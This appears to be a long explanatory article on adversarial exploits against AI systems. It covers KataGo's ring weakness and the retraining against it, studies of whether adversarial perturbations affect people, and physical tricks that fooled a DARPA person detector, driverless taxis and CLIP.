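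Across all the kinds of training, including training with labels, the worst result on CIFAR-10 pictures containing only robust features was 79% of the accuracy on ordinary images. The worst result with only non-robust features was 31%. When Ilyas and colleagues trained with labels, the two kinds of feature scored almost the same, 0.854 and 0.823. Perturbations also carried over well between differently designed networks trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, each tied to one way of learning.

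This restores some of the contrast between concepts and noise without relying on human words. A pattern is more like a concept if it helps with many different tasks, and the readable patterns do better by that standard than the noise-like ones. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo share KataGo's trouble with rings, but they all learned from self-play, as KataGo did. To apply the same test to Go, researchers could train a network on a different task, such as filling in stones missing from recorded games, and check whether it also misjudges rings.

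A third study divides the errors differently. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one network, then gave the altered image to four others with the same design and training but different random starting weights. They measured how much the four networks' average answer changed, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means as much change as between two genuine images of the two classes. A high score means the attack altered a pattern that such networks generally learn from the data. A score near zero means the attack exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

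Both kinds occur, in proportions that depend on the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, when each pixel could change by at most one brightness level out of 255, 64% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 40% at three levels and 0.2% at eight.

The bugs behave like accidents. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment, accuracy was 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule. With perturbations designed to leave other networks unaffected, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing. Such perturbations were also easily disrupted. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked network again gave the correct label for 86% of the images, whereas 95% of images from an ordinary attack kept the false label.

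The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours networks whose accuracy survives small changes to their weights. At the smallest perturbation size, it cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5%. But it did not change the average size of the perturbation needed to alter the patterns shared between networks.

The useful distinction is between errors that come from what networks generally learn and errors that come from one network's weights. Human readability doesn't separate the two, because many perturbations that look like noise also fool other networks. The ring error is of the first kind. Several programs make it, and Pelrine's loose play suggests that the exploit works even when the moves are quite imprecise, which would be unlikely if the error were a bug in one set of weights. A person's success with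 an exploit is therefore good evidence that the error isn't specific to one network's weights.

Nobody has yet cleanly separated robust features from non-robust ones. A network trained on pictures meant to contain only robust features kept 42.2% accuracy against perturbations of three levels, but only 2.0% against perturbations of eight. The hardened network that supplied the features kept 61.6% at eight. Li and colleagues concluded from similar failures that the data can't be the only source of the weakness. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on such a network still altered shared patterns, and concluded that non-robust features had got back into the training pictures. If they are right, the test images that Springer and colleagues built probably contained some non-robust features too, which could explain part of the above-chance scores on those images.

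### People who have the concept and still go wrong

The sceptic's second objection is that exploits also work on people, and nobody concludes that those people lack the relevant concept. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the perturbations that fool image classifiers also affect people. One experiment used two altered versions of the same picture, one that pushed networks towards "cat" and one that pushed them towards "truck". The original picture could be of something else, such as an omelette. Participants looked at both versions for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, a truck.

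Even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels out of 255, the 389 participants made the choice that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They gave different answers to the two questions about the same pair of pictures, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted one. But a neural network that wasn't used to design the perturbations made the favoured choice 85.3% of the time, a bias about 18 times as large. And when people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 levels.

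This is good evidence that some of the patterns networks use also affect human vision, which makes those patterns harder to dismiss as noise. It is weak evidence that people are exploitable, because the participants leaned only slightly towards "cat" when they had to choose between two pictures of an omelette, and they still knew they were looking at an omelette.

In 2019, Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can guess how a machine will classify an odd image. Their images ranged from synthetic shapes and textures to pictures with obvious alterations, and people's choices tended to match the machine's. As Veerabadran and colleagues recount, Dujmović and colleagues later argued that the agreement was weak and depended on the images chosen and the experiment's design. To the extent that the agreement holds, people can predict a machine's error without making it themselves. Pelrine also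 predicts an error he doesn't share when he keeps building a wall that any sound opponent would break. The agreement also suggests that people have words for more machine errors than we would expect from how strange those errors look.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports larger effects, from a machine that learned to steer people's choices. In the simplest task, a person repeatedly picks one of two squares and sees a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for none. Before each choice, the machine decides which squares would give a reward. It tries to make the person favour one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session.

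Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many trials, so the team first trained a neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against this network. When the adversary played 157 new people, they chose the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% for the network. The team reports that adversaries also succeeded in a test of holding back a response and in a game of social exchange.

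In simulations, the adversary placed rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that one. A person who controlled the rewards could probably follow this rule roughly by hand.

The players understood what a reward was, and the adversary moved them well away from an even split. But they never learned whether the other square would have given a reward, so it was sensible to favour the one that had rewarded them more often. KataGo, by contrast, has all the information it needs to save the ring.

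Experts sometimes make mistakes even when they have all the information they need. In 2008 the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet reported on strong chess players who had to solve positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. After finding the familiar solution, the players said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered for the first. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. KataGo's search can miss a saving move in a similar way, because it gives few visits to moves that the policy output rates as unlikely.

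Experts can miss something elementary. In a 2006 game against the program Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik, then the world chess champion, overlooked a threat of checkmate on the next move. Nobody concluded that he lacked the concept of checkmate. So a blunder that a beginner might have avoided doesn't by itself show that a player lacks a concept.

These cases show that we can't infer a concept is missing just because an exploit works, but none closely matches the ring exploit. The chess players in the study overlooked a better solution after finding one that worked, and Kramnik had a single lapse that no opponent knew how to induce again. KataGo, by contrast, overlooks the danger to its ring for many turns in a row and across many games.

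### An opponent that doesn't remember

People also adapt. A professional who lost to a strange strategy would study the game, warn colleagues, and probably lose to it no more than once or twice. Two losses in 1,000 games would give the strategy a win rate of 0.2%, whereas the adversary won about 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

These two figures aren't comparable as measures of understanding. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's weights frozen, so it couldn't learn from a loss, however good its concepts were. A person with perfect understanding of Go but no memory of previous games might also lose to the same trick again and again. KataGo's repeated losses show that the exploit works reliably in many different games, but they don't show that the program is unable to correct the mistake.

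A fairer comparison would use only first games. Researchers could teach the exploit to several players, have each play one game against a professional who had never heard of it, and compare the results with those against KataGo. The professionals would almost certainly beat the ring exploit, because they know how to save a ring. KataGo's weights don't change between games, which can explain why it keeps losing in the same way but not why it loses the first game.

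How quickly people correct a mistake is also evidence of what they understand. A player who loses a large group can usually replay the game, see which liberties they failed to count, and avoid the mistake from then on. One example is enough because the player already has the concept and only has to apply it. KataGo doesn't learn during a match, so the same test requires retraining it and measuring how many examples it needs.

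Professionals resist the ring exploit, but the sceptic still has a strong reply. A machine designed the exploit for KataGo, and nobody has been able to design one for a professional in the same way. The adversary trained on about a million games. At two hours each, that many games against one person would take about 228 years without a break, and the person would have to forget each game before the next to avoid adapting. Such a search might find a type of position that a particular professional always gets wrong, and a weaker player might be able to learn to produce it.

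People have looked for weaknesses in each other's play for centuries and have found some. Go players know many trick plays, which are unsound moves that win against anyone who doesn't know the answer. But ordinary play is a poor way to find rare weaknesses. Years of it seem not to have revealed KataGo's trouble with rings, and it could easily have failed to reveal something similar in people. The fact that nobody has found a comparable weakness in professionals is therefore only weak evidence that they don't have one.

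Dezfouli and colleagues' approach offers a way to look for strategies that work on people. Their adversary moved the imitation network 26.4 points away from an even split and moved real people 20 points, so about three quarters of the effect carried over. In Go, researchers could train a network to imitate professionals, train an adversary against it, and have people try the resulting strategies on professionals who had never seen them. But the imitation network would have weaknesses of its own. If it misjudged large rings as KataGo does, the adversary would probably find that first, and the researchers would have to block one machine weakness after another before they found anything that also worked on people.

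## What retraining, a new architecture and inspection of the network have shown

Retraining KataGo on rings can help show whether its way of counting liberties lacks only one check or it can't represent rings in general. In the first case, a modest number of examples should also correct how it handles rings it has never seen. In the second, each round of retraining should help only with the rings it trained on. Researchers have attacked several networks that KataGo's developers retrained in this way.

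### Adding rings to KataGo's training

Wu spent several hours choosing ring positions from the adversary's games. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions like these, with the trap already partly built. Go players later found other ring arrangements that the program misjudged. As the developers added these, the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

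The original adversary gradually stopped winning. It had won every game against KataGo playing without search, but it won only 118 of 2,000 against the May 2023 network, and none of 400 when that network used search. Wang and colleagues found that three designs of KataGo network, all trained on the same games, improved at about the same rate.

After further training against the retrained networks, the adversary began to win again. It still captured a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

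Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. For several months they kept switching their adversary's target to KataGo's latest release, so they call it the continuous adversary. It won 65% of games against the network of December 2023. In February 2024 Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training, and the adversary won only 3% against the network of May 2024. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary retrained by Wang and colleagues and continued its training against the May 2024 network. They call this one the big adversary because it builds larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games against that network.

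| KataGo network | Adversary | Further training (GPU-days) | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | Original | – | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Big | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

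A GPU-day here is a day of computing on one V100 graphics processor. The 17.5% comes from only 40 games.

These results look partly like a cycle that a participant in the LessWrong discussion had imagined, in which the network learns to guard one corner, the adversary moves to another, and the network forgets its old defence. But the retrained KataGo networks kept beating the adversaries whose positions they had trained on.

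KataGo also learned the second batch of examples faster. After the first batch, the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall sharply. After the second, the continuous adversary's win rate fell much sooner. The earlier practice with rings may have taught KataGo something that carried over, or the second defence may have been easier to learn because the continuous adversary built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time.

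### What an adversary's win rate measures

An adversary could win 75% of its games even if KataGo misjudged far fewer than 75% of rings. Suppose rings come in 1,000 kinds, KataGo at first misjudged them all, and retraining fixed 990. KataGo would then judge about 99% of a random sample of rings correctly. But an adversary that trains on hundreds of thousands of games could find one of the ten remaining kinds and build it every time, so it might still win most of its games.

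The win rates therefore show that an adversary can still reach a weakness, but not how large the weakness is. To measure its size, researchers could collect rings of many sizes, shapes and locations, keep them out of training, and count how many the network judges correctly. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues report such a test. A person who understood one ring would almost certainly judge the others correctly, because the same reasoning applies to all of them.

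Tseng and colleagues played their adversaries against networks other than the intended targets, including a series that the team had retrained. The results give a rough idea of how networks perform against adversaries they have not faced before.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For this series, the researchers trained the June 2022 network to beat the original adversary. They then froze it and trained the adversary to beat it, and repeated the process for nine rounds. In each defence round, 18% of the games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. KataGo's developers had used a far smaller share of ring games because they didn't want to weaken its normal play.

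In each round, the retrained network soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was trained to beat, using 256 visits a move. It rarely reached 100%, even though that adversary plays Go badly. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the last adversary, which no network in the series had trained against, won 59% of games against the final network when that network used 4,096 visits a move, and 42% when it used 65,536.

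Every adversary in the series used a ring, but the details varied. One put a small living group inside the ring, and the next put a very large group there. Later adversaries marked out their own territory first and let KataGo invade it, so the ring formed around stones at the edge of that territory. The last one built a small diamond of stones, which KataGo enclosed in a square. Pelrine, who analysed the games, thought a human who could beat one version could almost certainly beat them all.

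Training against some kinds of ring gave the networks partial protection against another kind. The first four networks in the series got steadily better at resisting the continuous adversary, although none of them had trained against it. Later networks did not improve further. If each repair covered only the variants shown in training, the early improvement should not have happened.

The retrained networks also shared some of their remaining weaknesses. The last adversary in the series won 36% of games against KataGo's official network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. KataGo's developers had retrained the official network in a different way, on different positions. If each repair had left its own random errors, an adversary trained against one network should have had little success against the other.

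Tseng and colleagues also tested the final network against an adversary independent of the nine rounds. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had settled on rings, and trained it against the final network. It still settled on rings, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits, although its training used less than 5% of the computing used to train the network.

This adversary leads KataGo to build a ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-space gap. It is normally a very safe connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the defender plays on the other. Once the adversary has surrounded the ring, it threatens to cut a joint. KataGo defends the joint, which uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could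 have saved the ring by capturing one of the many adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

The final network resisted this attack much better with more search. At 4,096 visits the adversary's win rate fell to 4%, and the adversary had stopped improving in training. A different ring adversary, which begins by passing several times, won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues warn against treating the adversaries' failures as proof of a sound defence. Three of the nine adversaries in the main series had also made little progress, but the last of the nine beat every network in the series, including those that had seemed resistant.

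The retraining made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final one, a gap of about 107 rating points. Both are still far stronger than any person.

### A flaw without a ring

Tseng and colleagues found another way to beat the December 2023 network and called it the gift attack. It depends on a rule in most versions of Go that forbids recreating an earlier position. Without this rule, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever.

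KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary can then capture both by playing a single stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but doing so here would restore the position from before KataGo added its stone, and the rule against repeating a position forbids that. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that one of its dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

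The gift is a strange mistake because KataGo's input marks the moves that the rule forbids, and the exchange wouldn't benefit KataGo even without the rule. A person would connect the stones instead of offering them.

Training the gift adversary took about 6% as much computing as training the network, and the adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits. It did much worse when KataGo searched more, and it won no games against the June 2022 network even at four visits. The flaw seems to be older than the network the adversary beat, because Wu found that earlier networks also misjudged positions from the adversary's games. After he added some of these positions to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network. The researchers didn't train a new gift adversary against that network, so it is unknown whether the repair extends to other versions of the gift.

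Participants in the LessWrong discussion asked whether KataGo has one or two bugs or an endless supply. It has at least two besides the passing exploit, the ring error and the gift. The gift has nothing to do with rings or with counting around a loop, so Wu's explanation of the ring error can't account for all of KataGo's elementary mistakes. Still, most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found used rings, including the one from an adversary that started without them.

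### Which of the new attacks a person can play

Pelrine studied the records of four of these attacks and tried to carry them out without a computer's help.

| Attack | Opponent | Visits | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all failed |
| Continuous adversary's ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
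| Big adversary's ring | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Ring against a vision transformer | Tseng and colleagues' own program | 65,536 | Won; the easiest of the four attacks |

The gift attack is easy to understand but hard to execute against a program that searches. KataGo has to search the local position deeply enough to rate the gift highly, but not deeply enough to find the disaster a few moves later. It plays elsewhere if there are valuable points there, and otherwise it searches the local position further and finds the danger. The machine adversary can apparently balance the whole board so that KataGo's search stops between these two points, but a person can't do so reliably. In the terms used earlier, the exploit has low tolerance once KataGo searches.

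The attacker can keep delaying the ring's capture by giving the surrounding groups more liberties, so a deeper search can still miss it. The attack works better when KataGo searches less near the ring.

Pelrine found the continuous adversary's ring the hardest to use. He carefully copied its distinctive inner shape but still failed many times. When he did win, his final threat to the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have kept KataGo from searching the moves that followed. KataGo also missed the right reply to that move at 4,096 visits. But the machine adversary doesn't seem to use such double threats. It may be exploiting blind spots too subtle for a person to see, or its strategy may have a part that Pelrine didn't find.

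After a year of ring training, a person could still learn to beat KataGo with a ring attack. An expert could barely reproduce the best attack previously found, but the big adversary's ring beat the same December 2023 network, and Pelrine needed only three attempts to learn it. The main difficulty was making the inner group large without letting KataGo invade it or connect the ring to its other groups. One expert and a handful of games can't give a reliable success rate. But a person is unlikely to hit a tiny gap on the third attempt, so the weakness in that network was probably still fairly wide, rather than one that required near-machine precision to exploit.

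The May 2024 network is the latest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and Pelrine's games were against the previous one. That month, KataGo's developers began to release larger and stronger networks, which the researchers left out because their modified software couldn't run them without more work. These results don't show how KataGo's networks of 2025 and 2026 handle rings. The newer networks may have had much more practice, but every version the researchers attacked could still be beaten with some ring.

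### Replacing convolution

Wu attributed the weakness to both convolution and a shortage of large rings in the training games. It was reasonable to suspect convolution because the other programs known to share the weakness also use it, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a program around a vision transformer. A transformer can combine information from any two parts of the board in a single layer, so it doesn't need to pass totals from point to point. Theirs has 16 layers and divides the board into two-by-two squares of points. The program learned entirely from games against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness by imitating a convolutional program.

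The researchers estimate that the system plays at about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits, and slightly above that level at 65,536. It reached ninth place in the KGS rankings and won two of three games against professionals, but it still misjudged rings. After the researchers trained the original adversary against it for another 409 GPU-days, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

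The program also fails on small boards, which suggests the problem isn't that 16 layers are too few to take in a large ring. It lost to the adversary on 13-by-13 boards and misjudged a position that the researchers built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but over ten trials at 512 visits the program gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White dropped to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly, giving White 6.5%. Tseng and colleagues think a slightly deeper transformer wouldn't help, though they don't rule out a much deeper one.

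The adversary that had learned to beat the transformer also easily beat a small convolutional network trained in the same way for comparison, so it wasn't using a quirk of transformers. Both programs became vulnerable early in training, and more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. This happened at a lower level of play for the convolutional network, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more resistant.

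The experiment refutes the claim that convolution is the cause. The result is consistent with the rest of Wu's explanation, because a transformer also has to learn which stones belong together and how many liberties they have. It too will keep any simple rule that predicts the results of its games. Its training contained no specially added rings, so it had the same shortage of examples as KataGo before December 2022.

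A gap in the training data can produce the same weakness in programs with different architectures, as another of the transformer's losses shows. The professional Ryan Li beat it with the Flying Dagger opening. KataGo's developers had dealt with a weakness in that opening by adding positions from it to the training data. Tseng and colleagues didn't have those positions, and their transformer developed what seems to be the same weakness.

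Combining the two designs has worked better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On a set of ring positions, its mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for a convolutional network. The average probability that the original adversary's attack would work fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. ResTNet predicted the outcome of ladders correctly 80.01% of the time, up from 59.15%.

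The improvement is large, but the remaining error may be large too. Programs of this type usually score a certain win as +1 and a certain loss as −1. If ResTNet does the same, a network that gave every position a 50% chance would have a squared error of 1, and ResTNet would judge rings slightly less accurately than that. The convolutional network would do much worse because it was confidently wrong. ResTNet's developers also tested it only against the original adversary and left attacks designed specifically against it to later work. KataGo's retrained networks withstood the original adversary but not attacks designed specifically against them.

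### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for where the network begins to process a ring differently from a broken one. They compared its internal activity, layer by layer, on pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones, like those described earlier.

Each of the network's 256 channels holds one number for every point on the board. Up to layer 25, the two positions produced fairly similar numbers. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board.

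They also ran the June 2022 network and a retrained version of it on a single ring position. The same channels stood out, and retraining had changed them in much the same way as breaking the ring did. On this position, then, the retrained network responded to an intact ring somewhat as the old network responded to a broken one.

Two further comparisons support the link to rings. The difference in these channels was fainter but still visible when the ring was safe for other reasons, and it disappeared when the ring was already broken and the researchers moved a stone that had no effect on it.

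The June 2022 network therefore carried information that depended on whether the loop was closed. This counts against the most literal version of the claim that such programs fail to represent rings, but it doesn't show that the network had anything like a concept of a ring. If the network counted liberties by Wu's sum, closing the loop would raise the total and change whatever depends on it, even if nothing in the network represented a ring. The channels might also reflect the network's estimate of who is winning, which changed greatly between the two positions in some of these pairs.

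Wang and colleagues also caution that the error may begin well before layer 26, and that the channels there may only show its effects most clearly. When they compared the old and retrained networks at every layer, the differences were small up to about layer 11 and became pronounced between layers 16 and 22.

Researchers could help settle this by running the network on the intact ring, replacing the numbers in those channels with the ones from the broken ring, and checking whether the final estimate becomes correct. If it did, that would show that the error passes through these channels. Repeating the test at earlier layers could then trace where the error starts. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a place for targeted interventions, but they don't report any.

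Similar work on another program suggests that this is feasible. Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examines how Leela Zero judges ladders, the long forced chases described earlier, and reports that a very small set of the network's components is causally responsible for that judgement. This is a stronger finding than a difference in activity, because it identifies components that produce the judgement and not just ones that change along with it.

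In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the person who proposed the counting hypothesis suggested using the study's methods to look for the liberty-counting mechanism behind the ring exploit. He thought it might be best to start with eyes. A network only needs to count eyes up to two, while liberties can run into dozens, so there would be fewer patterns of activity to tell apart. If researchers found an eye-counting mechanism, they could check whether it counts one eye of a ring twice.

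In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) found traces of human Go ideas in these networks. They collected 10,000 games with written comments and trained a simple classifier to predict, from a network's internal activity, whether the comment on a position would mention a particular term. The classifier worked for terms such as "atari", which means that a group has one liberty left, both in a network trained to imitate games and in one trained by reinforcement learning.

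This makes it harder to argue that Go networks have nothing corresponding to a shortage of liberties. But the comments come from ordinary games, where Wu's sum and the correct count nearly always agree, so a classifier trained on the comments would work about equally well whichever one the network had learned. Researchers would have to run the classifier on rings to find out which it was.

### Endgames with known answers

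In most positions nobody knows the perfect move, so researchers can only compare KataGo with other programs or with human judgement. Some endgames are an exception, because most of the board is already settled and only a few small, separate areas are still in dispute. A program called an exact solver can work out the value of each area and combine these values to find every winning move.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo on endgame puzzles. They began with 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. White can win each one by half a point with perfect play. They added versions with clearer boundaries between the areas, positions from perfectly played continuations, and variants of one of the larger problems. The stronger of their two networks appears, from its name, to be one that Wang and colleagues had also tested. That network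 dates from after ring training began, and Wang's group's retrained adversary won 51 of 400 games against it at 4,096 visits.

| Positions | Number | Winning move without search | Winning move with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Variants of one large problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

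KataGo played out winning positions against the solver, with 500 visits a move. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games that started from perfect-game positions.

More search helped at first, but beyond a certain point the stronger network's success rate began to fall. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo never found it, even with more than 200,000 visits. After about 25,600 visits, nearly all of its search went to a losing move. In another problem, it chose a winning move after a short search but a losing one after a longer search. Its estimates for the winning and losing moves were about equally high, so extra search did little to help it distinguish them. Search fails for a similar reason when KataGo misjudges a ring.

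Husna and Müller also distinguished a winning move from the best local move, the one that gains the most in its own area. In 345 of the variants, KataGo without search always found a winning move but found the best local move only 73% of the time. They suggest that it concentrates on finding any win. One would expect this from its training, which does little to reward one move over another when both lead to the same result. Wu explains the ring error in a similar way.

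People can describe the pattern in these endgame errors. KataGo has trouble with long corridors, which are narrow passages into territory where several moves have nearly the same value, and it often chooses a simple capture over a move worth slightly more. But nobody could use the pattern to beat KataGo from an empty board, because they would first have to reach the endgame within half a point of it. The errors are also much smaller than KataGo's mistakes with rings, and a player would need advanced theory to avoid them.

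### What is left of each view

Training carried over to some unfamiliar rings, so the strict missing-concept view was wrong to predict that each repair would cover only the rings in the training games. A weaker version, that KataGo hadn't learned the general rule about rings, is well supported. After 17 months of examples, KataGo still lost most of its games to a new kind of ring, whereas a novice needs only a sentence or two of advice to defend against all of them.

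The channels at layer 26, the partial carry-over and the small endgame errors all fit the view that KataGo computes an approximately correct rule. But if it had lacked only one simple check, the first batch of examples should have fixed the problem. Wu had expected a correct count to be harder to learn and to take up more of the network. Training may instead have kept the faulty sum and added corrections for particular kinds of ring, which would explain why the defence improved but remained incomplete.

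No training so far has pushed the network strongly towards the correct rule. In KataGo's official training, rings appeared in well under 1% of games. Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share, but in each round the new ring games came from a single adversary with a narrow style. All nine defence rounds together took 282 GPU-days, about 1.3% of the compute used to train the June 2022 network. Long training on thousands of varied rings might still produce a general defence.

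A more favourable reading of the results is that KataGo is slowly becoming safe. Defending against any fixed attack has taken little compute, while attacks have come to need more. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that their retrained adversary would need 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had passed that mark against the undefended network after 2,223 GPU-days.

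The later results only partly support this, because attacks came to need more computing in absolute terms but not relative to the system they attacked. Counting all the training it inherited from earlier adversaries, the big adversary took 3,671 GPU-days to train, about 65% more than the original, and it won less often. But the computing used to train KataGo had nearly doubled by then. Tseng and colleagues, whose estimates of KataGo's training are higher than Wang and colleagues', estimate that the original adversary used 10% as much computing as its target and the big adversary used 9%.

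Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find them. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the defences. The researchers suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, or training a program against a population of different opponents instead of copies of itself.

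They also suggest letting the program keep learning while people attack it. This would remove one of the differences between KataGo and a person. Based on the figures above, such a program could adapt to an average attack of 568 GPU-days with about 31 GPU-days of retraining. Unlike a person who understood rings, it would still lose some games to each new kind of ring before it adapted.

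## Image recognition and physical tricks outside games

The rules of Go determine whether KataGo has misjudged a ring, but no rules define a person, an apple or a stop sign in the same way. Even so, people have fooled image recognition systems with tricks as simple as writing a word on a piece of paper. Some of these tricks show us something about a system's concepts, as Pelrine's wins do, but others that are just as easy to carry out show us almost nothing.

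### Marines who avoided walking

The closest match to the Go exploit comes from a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch the robot without being detected. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider.

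All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he approached.

These tricks all follow one short rule, which is to avoid looking like someone walking. The rule can also be followed in very different ways, since a somersault, a box and a tree have little in common and all of them worked. The Marines found the weakness themselves in a day, whereas people learned the ring exploit from a machine.

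The simplest explanation is that the detector responded to walking figures instead of people. During the six days of training, the two were nearly the same, so a rule for finding walking figures would have worked well. As with KataGo, we could say either that the system lacked the concept of a person or that it had learned an approximate rule for recognizing one. But the detector had much less opportunity to learn, since it may never have seen a somersault, while KataGo's training games probably included thousands of large rings.

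The somersaults are better evidence about the system's concept of a person than the box is. Anyone watching a somersaulting Marine in full view would recognise a person. The Marines under the box were hidden, so the system couldn't have recognised them by their shape. A guard would probably have worked out from the movement and giggling that someone was inside, but that takes knowledge of boxes and human behaviour as well as a concept of a person.

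The published accounts also give no detection rate for Marines who approached at a normal walk. The eight Marines included two pairs, so they made at most six separate approaches. If the system normally missed half the people who approached it, and each miss was independent, it would miss all six about 1.6% of the time, so the tricks would be the more likely explanation. But if it normally missed 90%, it would miss all six about 53% of the time even without the tricks.

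Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result doesn't reflect what AI could do by 2023. A retraining test like the ones on KataGo would have been more informative. The developers could have added somersaults to the training data and checked whether the system then also detected people crawling or doing cartwheels.

### A traffic cone on the bonnet

In 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began disabling driverless taxis in San Francisco to protest companies testing them on the city's streets. The group's instructions, quoted in Fortune (2023), were to find a traffic cone, make sure the car was empty and "gently place it on the car's hood". KQED reports dozens of such incidents and explains that the car stays frozen until someone removes the cone. According to The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones*, the group explained in its videos that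 any fairly large object would work.

This exploit is far easier than beating KataGo. A person can find it, understand it, carry it out and check that it worked without a computer or training. But it gives no evidence of whether the car can recognise a cone.

Hackaday's *Coning Cars for Fun and Non Profit* (2023) explains that the cone obstructs the sensors and cameras, and that some conditions make these cars stop as a precaution. The car may stop because its view is obstructed, or because its software detects an object on the bonnet and follows a rule against driving with one there. Stopping is reasonable in both cases. A human driver would also stop, then get out and remove the cone.

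A car that identified the cone perfectly would therefore behave like one that detected only a blocked camera. If both would stop every time, then by Bayes' rule, seeing cars stop doesn't change the probability of either explanation, however many cones people place on them. To learn what the car perceived, researchers would need its record of what it detected, or a different reaction. For example, if the car swerved as though the cone were standing in the road ahead, that would suggest it had misjudged where the cone was.

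The Marines' test didn't have this problem because the detector's output was itself a classification. It either reported a person or it didn't.

### A written word that outweighs an apple

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, learned to match pictures with text from the internet. It turns a picture into a list of numbers x and a caption into a list of numbers t, then scores how well they match:

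score = (x · t) / (|x| |t|)

CLIP classifies a picture by scoring it against captions such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod" and choosing the caption with the highest score. It turns the picture and each caption into lists of numbers, and the score is high when the two lists point in similar directions.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues fooled CLIP by putting handwritten labels on ordinary objects. In the best-known example, CLIP identified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI notes that the attack needs only pen and paper, and the researchers thought a six-year-old could do it.

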